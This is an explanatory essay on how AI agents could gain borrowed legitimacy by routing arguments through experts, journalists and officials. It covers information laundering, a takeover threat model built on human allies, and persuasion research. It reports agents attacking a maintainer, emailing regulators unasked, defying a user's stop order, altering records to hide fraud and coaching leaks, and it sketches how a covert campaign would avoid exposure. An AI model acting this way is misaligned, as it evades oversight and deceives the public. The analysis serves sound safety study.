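# How AI agents could gain credibility through journalists, experts and officials

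## What it means for an AI to speak through a trusted person

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as web search and email. Agents have no professional standing or public office, but they can write to people who do. If a respected scientist or journalist repeats what an agent wrote, the message reaches the public under that person's name. It then has borrowed legitimacy, which means that people believe it, or let it into a policy discussion, because of who repeated it and without anyone having checked it. An agent could seek borrowed legitimacy deliberately, for a hidden backer or for its own aims. It would then be a new kind of participant in influence operations, which are organised efforts to change opinions or decisions while hiding who is behind them.

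Agents already pick out experts and write to them. On 2 September 2026, the security specialist Bruce Schneier published two such emails in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The sender of one introduced itself as an autonomous instance of Claude, Anthropic's model, with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10 and a rule never to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. Captchas, minimum account ages and distrust of its internet address had kept it off one website after another. It complained that sites refuse an agent that labels itself just as they refuse a silent scraper, which rewards concealment. In the other email, an agent suggested that Schneier might find a survey of signup forms on Lemmy, a network of discussion sites, "worth a link".

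Suppose, as a hypothetical next step, that another expert receives the complaint about labelled agents, finds it convincing, and writes a column arguing that websites should provide a way in for AI agents that identify themselves. The column does not mention the email. A reporter quotes the expert in an article on web security, and an official drafting rules on automated access cites the article as evidence that specialists see a problem. AI agents and the companies that sell them would gain from a rule granting that access, but nobody reading the official's draft could tell that the argument for it came from an AI agent.

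A message sent through a trusted person involves four parties. The principal is the party whose aims the message serves. The agent writes and sends it. The intermediary is a real person or outlet with its own standing that passes it on, and the audience is whoever receives it from the intermediary. An audience can also become an intermediary, as when a reporter hears the message from an expert and then passes it on to readers in an article.

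| Step | What the party passing it on knows | What the next reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| The agent emails the expert | Its instructions, and perhaps who runs it | An argument from a stranger, perhaps with a statement that the sender is an AI |
| The expert writes a column | That an AI sent the argument, if the agent admitted it; seldom whose aims it serves | A specialist's own opinion |
| The reporter quotes the expert | The expert's name and record | A specialist's judgement, in an outlet the reader trusts |
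| The official cites the article | The outlet and the expert it quoted | Published evidence for a policy |

A person who set the agent to work knows about the email and can follow the later steps through public sources. The agent can follow them too if it has web search. The others in the chain see only the step before their own.

Even the expert, who is closest to the source, may know very little about it. In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Jonas Kgomo describes an email of 8 September 2026 from "Christopher", an agent on iLands, a platform whose agents can have their own email addresses. Christopher disclosed that it was an AI, but Kgomo could not tell whether a person had used software to contact him or the software had decided to do so, or who would take responsibility if he answered. Most of these emails are a nuisance at present. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam,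 Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, describes iLands agents doing useless tasks for strangers and then begging for money. Still, they mean it is no longer strange for an expert to receive an email from an AI agent.

### Placement, layering and integration

Researchers use the term "information laundering" for passing a message through successive people or outlets until its origin disappears. Adam Klein's *Hate Speech in the Information Age* uses the idea to explain how hate movements gain acceptance online through a "borrowed network of associations", as search engines, blogs and social networks connect them to respectable material. *Online Information Laundering* (Meleshevich and Schafer, 2018) takes the comparison with money laundering more literally and maps its three stages onto Russian disinformation. *Information Laundering in the Nordic-Baltic Region* (Carrasco Rodríguez, 2020), written for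 the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, turns those stages into a research method and applies it to 32 cases involving 570 separate actors in eight countries.

In money laundering, placement is the moment when illicit cash enters the financial system. For Meleshevich and Schafer, the equivalent is the first posting of misleading material on a website or social media account. In the chain above, it is the email to the expert, which is harder to trace than a public post. Carrasco Rodríguez connects laundered articles by comparing their publication times, structure, authors and links, and a private email leaves none of those traces in public.

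In money laundering, layering means moving funds between banks and products until nobody can connect them to the crime. Meleshevich and Schafer find two forms of it in disinformation. One is the use of middlemen with no apparent tie to the originator, which is the expert's role here. The other is the cascading citation, in which a claim passes from a weak source to stronger ones as each cites the one before. The reporter's quotation and the official's footnote are both cascading citations.

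Layering supplies reputation. Noah Arjomand, in *Information Laundering and Globalized Media*, distinguishes it from cloaking, where a single organisation makes itself look reliable, as when a fake news site copies the design of a real one. An agent that invents a human name and a university post is cloaking. Cloaking is limited because careful readers check a source's record as well as its appearance, and a record takes years to build. An agent that wins over a real professor can rely on that professor's existing record.

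In money laundering, integration is the stage at which the launderer can spend the money. The sources disagree about when information reaches the equivalent stage. Carrasco Rodríguez places it where legitimate media or social media users accept the material and it enters public debate, and Meleshevich and Schafer define it similarly. Arjomand places it later, when somebody uses the information to do something, as communist members of India's parliament did in 1972 when they demanded an inquiry based on a planted Soviet story. The chain is therefore complete when the reporter's article appears under the earlier definition, but only when the official cites the article under Arjomand's. Arjomand's definition fits better where the principal wants a decision and does not much care what the public thinks.

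The laundering analogy does not fit every case. Carrasco Rodríguez defines laundering as a process that legitimises false or deceitful information and distorts it along the way. In that framework, sharing material unaltered is only "source magnification", an increase in the number of sources that carry it. If an AI agent's argument were accurate and passed through the whole chain undistorted, it would not count as laundered under this definition. Arjomand offers a more useful measure, in which information is "dirty" to the degree that readers would interpret it differently if they could see where it came from. This covers a true claim with a hidden author, which is probably the harder case because a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with it.

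### How an intermediary gets involved

Studies of influence operations usually classify intermediaries as witting or unwitting, depending on whether they know the true principal. *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* (Starbird, Arif and Wilson, 2019) traces the idea of the "unwitting agent" to Lawrence Bittman, a former disinformation officer who defected in 1968, and notes that journalists often filled the role after receiving an anonymous tip that promised a scoop or suited their existing beliefs. AI agents complicate this classification because an expert may know that the sender is an AI but not who runs it or why.

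People differ in why they pass a message on, as well as in what they know. Some pass it on because the sender deceived them. A concealed agent, one that presents itself as a human, deceives the intermediary from the start. A self-declared agent, which says it is an AI, can still deceive by lying about its backer or its evidence.

Others do it for money, and those who are paid are often also deceived. In 2020 Russia's Internet Research Agency posed as a nonprofit news site, Peace Data, and offered freelance journalists up to $250 an article. The writers knew the site's name but not who was behind it. *How Journalists Become an Unwitting Cog in the Influence Machine* (Wanless and Walters, 2020) calls them "the camouflage" because the operation wanted real bylines to make the site look real.

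An expert who reads an AI's argument and thinks it is right may repeat it without being deceived or paid, often in better words than the original. In the LessWrong post *Information warfare historically revolved around human conduits*, trevor (2023) argued that people who take up a message use their own intelligence to spread it, and speculated that AI systems might learn to find the people best placed to do so. Agents now choose recipients by their published work. Tom's Guide's *This isn't a Turing test scenario* (2026) recounts how an agent signing itself "Isabella Cognita" wrote to Cameron Berg about his paper on whether language models report subjective experience, and offered its own viewpoint to help with further research. Choosing a researcher by topic is much simpler than predicting who will be persuaded, but it is an obvious first step.

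The remaining motive is attachment to the sender itself. Tom's Guide also reports that an agent asked the Oxford researcher Toby Ord for money to keep it running, saying it had chosen him because he had "thought carefully about AI welfare economics". If an appeal like that succeeds, it is because the recipient cares about the agent. An intermediary who is attached to the sender may speak up for it even if they know everything about it.

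These motives call for different responses. Telling a deceived person the truth will often be enough to stop them, and payments leave records. A persuaded expert has done nothing wrong, and might reasonably keep making the argument after learning its source. People who are attached to the agent are harder to predict, since they may take the disclosure as an attack on it.

### Whose aims the message serves

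In the simpler case, a person directs the agent. A company or state decides what it wants said and uses the agent to find experts and write to them. The agent makes the work cheaper and faster, but the arrangement is the same as it was before AI, and there is still someone behind it whose motive can be exposed.

In the other case, no person chose the message or the target. This can happen without the AI having secret plans. The clearest example so far is a personal attack in which the agent used no intermediary. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) describes what happened after Scott Shambaugh rejected code that an agent called MJ Rathbun had submitted to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. The agent researched him and published an 1,100-word piece attacking him. Its operator later came forward anonymously. By the operator's account, the agent's job was to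 find and fix bugs in scientific software, and the operator supervised it with replies of five to ten words. Also by that account, nobody told the agent to attack anyone, and nobody read the piece before it was published. The file that set the agent's personality included the line "Don't stand down" and described the agent as a "scientific programming God".

Shambaugh examined the evidence in detail, including the agent's unbroken 59 hours of activity and the differences in writing style between agent and operator. He estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had posed as an AI. He was a motivated investigator and had the operator's own statement, but he still left a one-in-four chance that a person was behind the attack. An expert who receives a single polite email has far less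 evidence for judging whether a person or an AI is behind it.

One might also object to speaking of an AI's "own" aims at all. In February 2026 an agent running on Claude emailed the philosopher Henry Shevlin about his paper on AI minds. It didn't say that it was an AI until the second paragraph, according to Fast Company Middle East's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*. In an exchange reported by Futurism, another philosopher, Jonathan Birch, replied that Claude had in effect been told to play an assistant unsure of its own consciousness, and "could equally well adopt a dramatically different persona". Birch is right that a developer's choices lie behind the character, but it doesn't follow that the developer chose to send the email. Anthropic shaped the model's manner and somebody else gave the agent memory and web access, yet neither need have wanted it to write to Shevlin.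 "Aims nobody gave it" is best read in the modest sense that nobody need have chosen the particular act, which the MJ Rathbun case supports. These cases don't establish the much stronger claim that a system has a lasting goal of its own and pursues it across many contacts.

*AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) describes SnitchBench, an early test of one narrow form of unrequested contact. It measures how often agents write to government authorities or media outlets when they come across evidence of great harm.

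### Laundering and ordinary endorsement

Experts routinely repeat other people's arguments, and that is a large part of what audiences want from them. If an AI agent finds something true and useful, and an expert checks it and says where it came from, the audience loses nothing. Three tests distinguish this from laundering a claim: whether the origin is hidden, whether the intermediary checked the claim, and whether the audience believes the endorsement is independent.

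Schneier printed the emails, said that AI agents had sent them, and left readers to argue about them. When one reader asked how autonomous the senders were, he replied that a human pretending to be an AI was possible, though both messages "read like AI speak". He did not vouch for the findings, and did not need to, because readers could see whose they were.

Suppose instead that an expert reruns the Lemmy survey, gets the same numbers and publishes them without mentioning the agent. The claim rests on the expert's own work, so most of its legitimacy is earned. But the audience cannot see who chose the question. An agent could send a dozen accurate findings to a dozen experts, all supporting looser rules for agents. Each finding would pass the expert's checks, but readers would still get a slanted picture because nobody had looked for findings on the other side.

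Independence therefore needs its own test. If the same agent wrote to two experts who then make the same point, their agreement may amount to one judgement rather than two. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, study a mass version of this, which they call cyborg propaganda, in which a campaign app sends thousands of real supporters AI-written posts, each in a different voice, to publish under their own names. The audience is right that the posters are human but wrong about where the posts came from and how independent they are. Kunst and colleagues also take seriously the defence that such tools let ordinary citizens combine their influence against richer and better-organised interests. That defence has some force when the supporters know what they have joined, but much less when an expert's readers believe they are getting the expert's own unprompted judgement.

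An outsider can rarely apply these tests from published text alone. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *IO Factory* that the visible pieces of a campaign may look ordinary, including "a real person repeating a message". The intermediary is better placed to apply the tests, and can at least say who made contact and what checking followed.

These criticisms could also apply to a good deal of normal journalism, since newspapers reprint press releases with light edits and run advertisements that resemble articles. Arjomand accepts the comparison. He finds no international consensus on where normal practice ends, and proposes ranking cases by how opaque the sourcing is, how much knowing the source would change a reader's interpretation, and how knowingly each participant acted. A case's rank therefore depends heavily on its subject. If an expert passes on an AI agent's correction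 of an arithmetic error in a published paper without credit, readers who later learn the source have little reason to change their minds. They have much more reason to do so if the expert passes on the agent's argument that websites should admit more AI agents.

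## Why an AI system might seek human spokespeople, and how far it could get

Some writers on AI safety worry that a successor to the agents that wrote to Schneier, Shevlin and Ord will have a lasting goal, hide it from the people who run it, and look for human allies. A well-known version of this argument is Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a blog post by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The reasoning breaks down into four premises:

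1. An AI system has an aim that its overseers reject, and it can plan well enough to pursue that aim.
2. The system lacks legal standing, physical reach and public trust.
3. People can supply all three.
4. What people supply is useful for almost any aim.

If all four hold, the system has a reason to win people over, whatever its aim. Researchers call such a subgoal instrumentally convergent, meaning that it helps with so many final aims that one can expect it without knowing the system's aim.

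Karnofsky focuses mostly on the standing and reach that human allies could give AI systems. In his scenario, the allies rent servers and buy property where AI systems can run without anyone shutting them down. The authorities would find this hard to detect because a human officially owns the property. He suggests that AIs could recruit allies through manipulation, deception, threats, and sincere promises that the AIs will probably end up in charge and will reward those who helped. He also thinks AIs might be able to threaten political leaders and the heads of companies that run many AIs.

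A spokesperson is a different kind of ally, who helps an AI system mainly by being someone people trust. They can argue in public for a policy that suits the system without renting a server for it or even knowing it exists.

### From a persuaded expert to a catastrophe

Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean people being killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. He excludes subtle manipulation from the definition and counts AI propaganda as a real but lesser concern. Persuading a columnist falls far short of defeat in this sense, so the argument needs an explanation of how it could lead there.

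Human spokespeople would most likely help an AI system by influencing decisions about AI itself. Companies and governments rely on experts when they decide how closely to inspect a model, which networks it may use and when to turn it off. If several respected specialists presented an AI system's arguments under their own names, decision-makers might skip a test they would otherwise have required, give agents wider access, or come to see a shutdown as wasteful or cruel. Each such decision would make the next one easier to influence and leave fewer people in a position to notice. Late in Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs have their own base and enough human allies that governments hesitate to attack it, while the scale of the threat remains unclear. Human spokespeople could add to both the hesitation and the uncertainty.

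Captured policy is a slower version of the same path. A law that guarantees agents access to websites, or limits what inspectors may look at, stays in force even after the experts who argued for it change their minds. Even if the AI won no particular argument, expert statements could become less reliable in general, which would make people worse at noticing problems of every kind, including this one. Society might then lose the ability to correct course well before anything that looked like a takeover.

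*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Karnofsky leaves out the likely geopolitical context and the messiness it brings. That seems right, though it is hard to say whether this context would help or hinder an AI. Rival states watch each other's experts and officials for foreign influence, and they might catch an AI's campaign by accident. But rivalry could also give an AI a protector, and Karnofsky does mention that AIs might strike a deal with a government.

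### Where the premises are weak

Karnofsky assumes the first premise without arguing for it. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" humans keep building systems that work together to overthrow them, and leaves the question of why to other posts. His argument therefore gives a reason to expect that a system whose aims people reject would seek allies, but it doesn't address whether such a system is likely to exist.

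The second premise is true of an agent emailing strangers, but less true of an AI system that already works inside an institution. A model that drafts a ministry's briefing papers has the ministry's standing as long as nobody checks the drafts closely, so it doesn't need a sympathetic professor. Karnofsky expects that, by default, people will put AI systems into high-level decision-making because they benefit from doing so. He expects malicious systems in that position to behave well and wait. Writing to outsiders would risk discovery and gain them little. Spokespeople matter more to a system that doesn't yet work inside an institution, or one whose permissions somebody is threatening to cut.

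The third premise raises the question of whether an AI could persuade the people it needs. One reason for doubt is that humans evolved among others who wanted to exploit them, so a short exchange with an untrusted stranger should seldom change what they do about anything important. Friends and partners have much more influence because they give time and personal attention. Human propagandists can't do that for many people, but AI systems might be able to. Karnofsky assumes that a system able to do any remote worker's job arrives around 2036. From estimates of training and running costs, he calculates that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. A tiny fraction of those copies could keep up a personal correspondence with every expert and official who mattered. These numbers are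 rough and depend on one report's cost model, but they make a months-long correspondence a more realistic danger than a single clever email.

Promising people rewards looks less effective for an AI than persuading them. No court would enforce the promise, so a helper would have to believe both that the AI will win and that it will keep its word afterwards. Someone convinced by an argument doesn't need to believe either.

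The fourth premise is about usefulness, which depends on how much time the system has. Schneier's first correspondent had only a day to make its money, and winning a trusted ally takes far longer. Training a model to be persuasive in conversation is also probably easier than training it to carry out a plan over many months, because feedback on a conversation arrives within minutes. Very persuasive models could therefore exist for some years before any system could run a long campaign for itself. During that period, a persuasive agent would usually be acting on behalf of a person.

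### Why not persuade the public directly, or invent the spokespeople?

A system good enough to win over a professor could perhaps win over the public without one. Trials find that models can change people's minds through direct persuasion, but reaching those people is harder. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Twitter campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran in 2016. About 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute part of this to human operators being expensive and slow, limits that AI would reduce. But the principal may not need to persuade the public. If it wants one clause removed from a draft rule, it needs to persuade the few officials who write the rule, and they give more weight to a specialist they know than to many social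 media posts.

Mass AI posting could give an AI system that wanted attention more reason to work through well-known people. Schroeder and colleagues expect that when AI-written posts fill the feeds, readers and ranking algorithms will fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame, which would concentrate attention on celebrities, politicians and established outlets. They add that this might be good for society if people turn to accountable journalism, which can improve attribution. Even then, the AI system would have the same incentive to seek out people with an audience.

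An AI system could invent people more easily than it could recruit them. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, is largely about invented people. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memories, coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people respond, operate with minimal human oversight, and can work across several platforms. A swarm could make a fringe opinion look like the view of many independent people, and readers tend to adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think.

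The objection is largely right about mass opinion, where invented people may be enough. They are less effective where an institution checks identity. An invented toxicologist cannot appear in person at a hearing and has no colleagues to vouch for their work. A sensible campaign would probably use both invented people and real spokespeople. The swarm could create what looks like public concern, which a real journalist could then report without being contacted.

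The remaining objection is that the people an AI approached would expose it. This has some support, since Schneier, Kgomo and Berg all published the emails they received. Suppose that one recipient in twenty would publish an approach, and that each decides independently. The chance of at least one recipient publishing would then be 40% for an agent that wrote to ten people and 92% for one that wrote to fifty, so large campaigns are likely to leak.

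But a recipient can expose only the emails they see. Publishing one email from an unknown agent with an interesting argument would show readers only that such emails exist, which they already know. To detect a campaign, someone would have to compare many emails with different wording and senders. An expert who finds the argument convincing is the most useful intermediary and has the least reason to complain about it. An AI that understood this would write to a few carefully chosen people to keep the risk of exposure low. Schroeder and colleagues also point out that some operators may welcome discovery, because it leaves the public unsure whom to believe.

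Karnofsky answers a broader version of the objection, that people would see warning signs of an AI takeover and stop it in time. He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to civil wars, where people can go quickly from "not fighting" to "fighting" once they see a chance of success. The comparison suits an armed uprising better than a policy campaign, which usually takes months and passes through consultations and hearings. People should therefore have more time to react to a policy campaign, provided somebody recognises what is happening.

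### What models do when nobody asks them to contact anyone

Developers have some evidence on whether models are inclined to contact outsiders, because they test how models behave when they can send email and have a reason to. The best-known case is in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the document on capabilities and risks that Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. While working as an information assistant at a simulated pharmaceutical company, the model found plans to hide 55 serious adverse events from a drug trial. A simulated user had asked it a simple, loosely related question. Before the user could step in, the model emailed the US Food and Drug Administration and the health department's inspector general, and copied the financial regulator's whistleblower address and the investigative news organisation ProPublica.

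Testers had encouraged the model to take the initiative through its system prompt, the standing instruction a deployer gives a model, which told it to act boldly in service of its values and to follow its conscience even against routine procedure. Anthropic saw similar but less extreme actions under subtler prompts. The model signed the email "AI Assistant", followed by the title "Clinical Data Analyst" and the company's name. It disclosed that it was an AI but also claimed a professional position, which would have made the message more credible to a reader who skimmed the first line of the signature.

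To see how common such initiative was, Anthropic had an AI classifier read 414 test conversations and count surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly asked for. It found 58 cases for Claude Opus 4 (14%), 36 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside it, and 42 and 45 for two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7. Only some of these were emails to outsiders, and Anthropic acknowledges that the rates also depend on which scenarios the testers chose. The company thought such whistleblowing might be right in principle but could go wrong when a model had incomplete or misleading information.

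Later models from other developers have done similar things. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who was closing his company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, the model helped send investors a misleading notice, then found stronger evidence of the fraud and passed it to the lawyer handling the closure. Marcus told it to stop taking actions, but while he was away it wrote to warn the investors not to rely on the notice. In 13 of 20 other runs, it altered company records in ways that could hide the evidence. Its behaviour varied so much between runs that "inclination" may be too strong a word.

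Lynch and colleagues also report cases in which models coached humans to disclose confidential information. Of their findings, this is the closest to using a spokesperson, because a person makes the disclosure while the model stays in the background. They caution that they deliberately looked for failures, often adjusted scenarios to the models they were testing, and cannot rule out that a model suspected it was being tested but did not write this down.

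*Why did my model do that?*, an Alignment Forum post on how to investigate unexpected model behaviour, describes a less overt case. The researchers asked a model to improve a funding pitch from a company based in Myanmar. They included a legal review in the files, which showed that the company's main client used the product for mass surveillance and targeting. Sometimes the model added its own concerns to the email to the investor. If the company had sent that version without rereading it, the investor would have received the model's concerns under the company's name.

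In real use as well, agents have posted messages on outside websites that nobody had authorised.

These results support part of the ally argument. Models that could not stop a fraud themselves looked for people with the authority to do so, and picked sensible ones. But they did it for the sake of patients and investors, which is close to what their developers train them to care about. They usually wrote once, stated the problem openly and did not try to build a relationship. A system recruiting support for its own rejected aims would have to do nearly the opposite, and these tests found no model doing this. They do show that a model may write to a regulator or a reporter without being told to contact anyone.

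### What simulated campaigns show about capability

To study how well agents can run a campaign, researchers build artificial social networks and fill them with language models. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) put 50 agents on a network modelled on Twitter. Ten were operators instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real accounts in a dataset on the 2020 US election. Half of these users were sympathetic to the campaign and half were opposed.

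The researchers compared three conditions. In one, each operator knew only the goal. In another, operators also knew who their teammates were. In the most organised, operators met every five steps to review results and propose tactics, and a separate agent combined their proposals into a shared plan. Each simulation ran for 50 steps, and they repeated every condition three times.

Telling the operators who their teammates were made nearly as much difference as letting them plan together. When operators knew only the goal, 82% of their re-shares were of one another's posts, compared with 96% when they knew their teammates and 94% when they planned. Ordinary users re-shared each operator post an average of 0.75 times when operators knew only the goal, 1.02 times when they knew their teammates, and 1.19 times when they planned. Over 80% of sympathetic users adopted the hashtag after seeing it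 in ten or fewer campaign posts, and opposed users took considerably longer.

Coordination did not spread engagement more evenly across the audience. Orlando and colleagues scored how evenly each operator's interactions were distributed over ordinary users, and the score stayed at about 0.62 in all three conditions. Better-organised operators got more re-shares, but from much the same spread of users. With only three runs per condition, it is very uncertain whether real networks behave this way. If they do, a campaign that wanted a new audience would do better to find an intermediary who already had one.

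The simulated operators chose their own tactics, but the researchers gave them the goal. Ballon (2026), in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, the University of Southern California's account of the work, describes a real-world equivalent in which a hostile government or political operative also sets the goal and names the team, and the agents then take over. The article adds that the researchers later found consistent results with 500 agents, and that Luca Luceri, one of the lead scientists, was careful to call the study only a simulation.

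IO Factory, the August 2026 simulator from Olejnik and colleagues, is much larger. Its main experiments used 10,000 simulated civilians. The active runs added 1,000 operators and a "manager", a hidden AI component that reviewed progress and sent the operators guidance. The researchers paired each active run with a baseline run that had the same civilians but no campaign, and they made 13 pairs for each design. The campaign moved through ten fixed phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation, including one the researchers called laundering.

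The experiments measured how much further civilians moved in the campaign's direction than in the baseline, on a scale from 0 to 10. Support for eating insects rose by an extra 0.132 points and trust in Russia by 0.130. In a separate experiment, trust in public institutions fell by an extra 0.336. All three differences were statistically significant, but they were only about 1% to 3% of the scale. The population also had one operator for every ten civilians, far more than a campaign could expect on a large platform.

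The way the simulator changes a civilian's mind limits what it can say about trusted people. When a civilian sees a relevant post, Olejnik and colleagues calculate the change in opinion by multiplying seven quantities:

change = persuasiveness of the post × trust in its source × how readily this civilian updates × a discount for repetition × a general update rate × the post's direction × confidence in the reading

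A separate language model judges the persuasiveness, direction and confidence. Because the terms multiply, doubling a civilian's trust in the source doubles the effect of the post. This is a reasonable assumption, but it means the simulation can't serve as evidence that trusted messengers persuade better. The results are also unclear about how much ordinary users helped as intermediaries. Civilians' relay activity was low in the first experiment and almost zero in the one on public institutions. But a separate measure of the reach that passed through civilians was above 9,000 in both, while only about half of the civilians had a recorded interaction with an operator.

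Olejnik and colleagues say that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. A simulated civilian has no job to lose, no editor, and no colleague to call to check whether a story is true. Those would be the most important factors if an agent approached a journalist or an official.

| Test | Who chose the goal | What the model decided | Who received the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4 | The model, after an instruction to act boldly | Whether to write, to whom and what | Simulated regulators and press |
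| Lynch and colleagues, fraud scenario | The model, against the user's order to stop | Whether to write, to whom and what | A simulated lawyer and investors |
| Orlando and colleagues | The researchers, by prompt | Posts, re-shares and tactics | 40 simulated users |
| Olejnik and colleagues | The researchers, by configuration | Storylines, posts and guidance, within fixed phases | 10,000 simulated civilians |

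The tests in which a model chose its own goal involved only a few messages. Only the simulations had sustained campaigns, and in those the researchers chose the goal. The threat argument requires a single system that both chooses its own goal and sustains a campaign, and none of these four tests covered that combination.

Most of the scenarios Schroeder and colleagues describe have a human adversary running thousands of AI personas. But they also discuss swarms that develop their own norms and division of labour, and that might abandon the constraints their designers built in. A campaign could then begin with a person's goal and drift away from it. This possibility should be tested, but it has not been shown to happen; their article is a policy argument, and they present its routes to harm as conditional claims.

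### Persuasion in the developers' safety frameworks

The largest developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they watch for and what they will do if a model reaches them, but they disagree about whether to include persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. The April 2025 revision removed persuasion, and OpenAI said it would handle the risk by other means, including its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings over the course of interactions with the model.

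The wording of DeepMind's threshold fits a chatbot that talks a user into something. It fits less well when an agent persuades an expert who then persuades an official, because the official never interacts with the model. The threshold might cover the expert's conversation with the model, but on its own that conversation could look like a harmless exchange about web security. A test that measures how much a model persuades the person it talks to would miss most of the effect.

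Anthropic included a test of "malicious agentic influence campaigns" in a later system card, under malicious use of agents, where the danger comes from a person with bad intentions. Focusing on human misuse is probably the right priority for now, because there is little evidence of AI systems campaigning for themselves.

Developers mostly set out what an agent may do on its own initiative in documents describing how their models should behave. Lynch and colleagues quote OpenAI's Model Spec, as it stood in summer 2026, which told models not to pursue additional goals, including "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality". By that rule, GPT-5.5 should have refused to help Marcus and left the investors alone. Anthropic's constitution for Claude likewise tells the model to raise concerns or decline the task. Both rules would also forbid an agent to lobby an official for an aim of its own. But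 they work only as well as training makes models follow them. In the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 broke OpenAI's rules by helping to hide the fraud in some runs and by exposing it in another.

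## How much a trusted messenger adds to a message

An AI system gains from a human spokesperson only if the spokesperson's name changes how people respond. Psychologists study this as source credibility, an audience's judgement of how expert and trustworthy a speaker is. A trusted name might make readers more likely to believe a message, or it might bring the message to people who would not otherwise have read it. Experiments have found both effects, and some recent ones suggest that wider reach matters more than the early research implied.

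### The same article under two names

The classic test is Hovland and Weiss's *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951). Students in a Yale history course read four short articles on current controversies, each with the name of its supposed author or publication at the end. Different students saw different names on the same text. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine carried the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer for some students and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* for others. In the class, 94% rated Oppenheimer as trustworthy and 1% rated *Pravda* as trustworthy.

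Hovland and Weiss asked the students for their opinions five days before the reading, immediately after it and four weeks later. They presented the first questionnaire as an unrelated national survey so students would not connect it with the articles. Attendance was optional, and the main analysis covers the 61 students who attended all three times, which gives 244 readings.

For trusted sources, the share of readings after which a student moved towards the article's position was 23.0 percentage points higher than the share after which a student moved away. For distrusted sources, the difference was 6.6 points. Students learned the facts about equally well from both, scoring 84% and 82% on a quiz, so the source's name affected whether they accepted the argument. The gap between trusted and distrusted sources varied widely by topic. It was 36 points for the submarine article, but on the future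 of cinemas a gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune*. Each topic's comparison rests on about 60 readings, so the differences between topics may be noise.

As Hovland and Weiss pointed out, the experiment had no neutral source, so nobody can tell how much of the 16-point gap came from Oppenheimer helping the message and how much from *Pravda* hurting it. An AI agent choosing between writing under its own name and going through a professor would want to know how much more persuasive the professor is than an unknown sender. That difference is probably smaller than the one between Oppenheimer and *Pravda*.

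Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. The effect of trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 points to about 12%, while that of distrusted sources had risen by 7.4 points to about 14%. Hovland and Weiss thought that students still remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with the source, so they had less reason to reject those from distrusted sources. They called the delayed gain a "sleeper effect", a term from earlier research on US Army films.

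A true sleeper effect, in which a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive over time, has replicated only under narrow conditions. The gap in persuasion between trusted and distrusted sources can also shrink because people forget what the trusted source told them. According to the textbook chapter *Persuasion and Attitude Change*, Anthony Pratkanis and his colleagues produced a true sleeper effect reliably only when people noticed the important arguments, learned of the reason for distrust after reading, and then immediately rated how trustworthy the communicator was. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled the available studies and found largely the same pattern. Persuasion increased when both the arguments and the reason for distrust had a strong initial impact, and it increased more when the reason for distrust came after the arguments.

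These conditions are rare in ordinary reading, but they resemble what happens when somebody exposes a laundered message. If readers find an expert's column convincing and a journalist reveals weeks later who was behind it, their opinion of the argument might fall only temporarily. *How People Can Become Persuaded by Weak Messages Presented by Credible Communicators* (Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento, 2017) describes a second kind of sleeper effect, in which a weak message from a credible source becomes more persuasive over time. If this holds outside the laboratory, a principal with poor arguments would have even more reason to want a respected name on them.

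### What the reviews found

Pornpitakpan's *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004) reviewed five decades of experiments and found that highly credible sources were generally more persuasive than less credible ones. But when researchers also varied other factors, they found conditions in which less credible sources were more persuasive. A campaign that always used the most eminent person available would therefore sometimes pick a less persuasive messenger.

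An older meta-analysis, *Source effects in communication and persuasion research*, found that changing a message's source explained an average of 9% of the variance in outcomes. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.3, a respectable effect for a one-line change to a text. But the average covers only studies that reported significant findings, so the true figure is probably lower.

More recent reviews often measure something other than persuasion. Ou and Ho (2024), in *Factors associated with information credibility perceptions*, combined 85 studies of what makes people judge information credible, and describe the earlier findings as mixed. A reader can find a source credible and still not change their mind. *Should We Retire the Concept of Source Credibility?* (2025), in *Science Communication*, notes that polarisation over science and the erosion of expert authority make it harder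 to assume that a credible speaker is also persuasive.

### What journalists and columnists add

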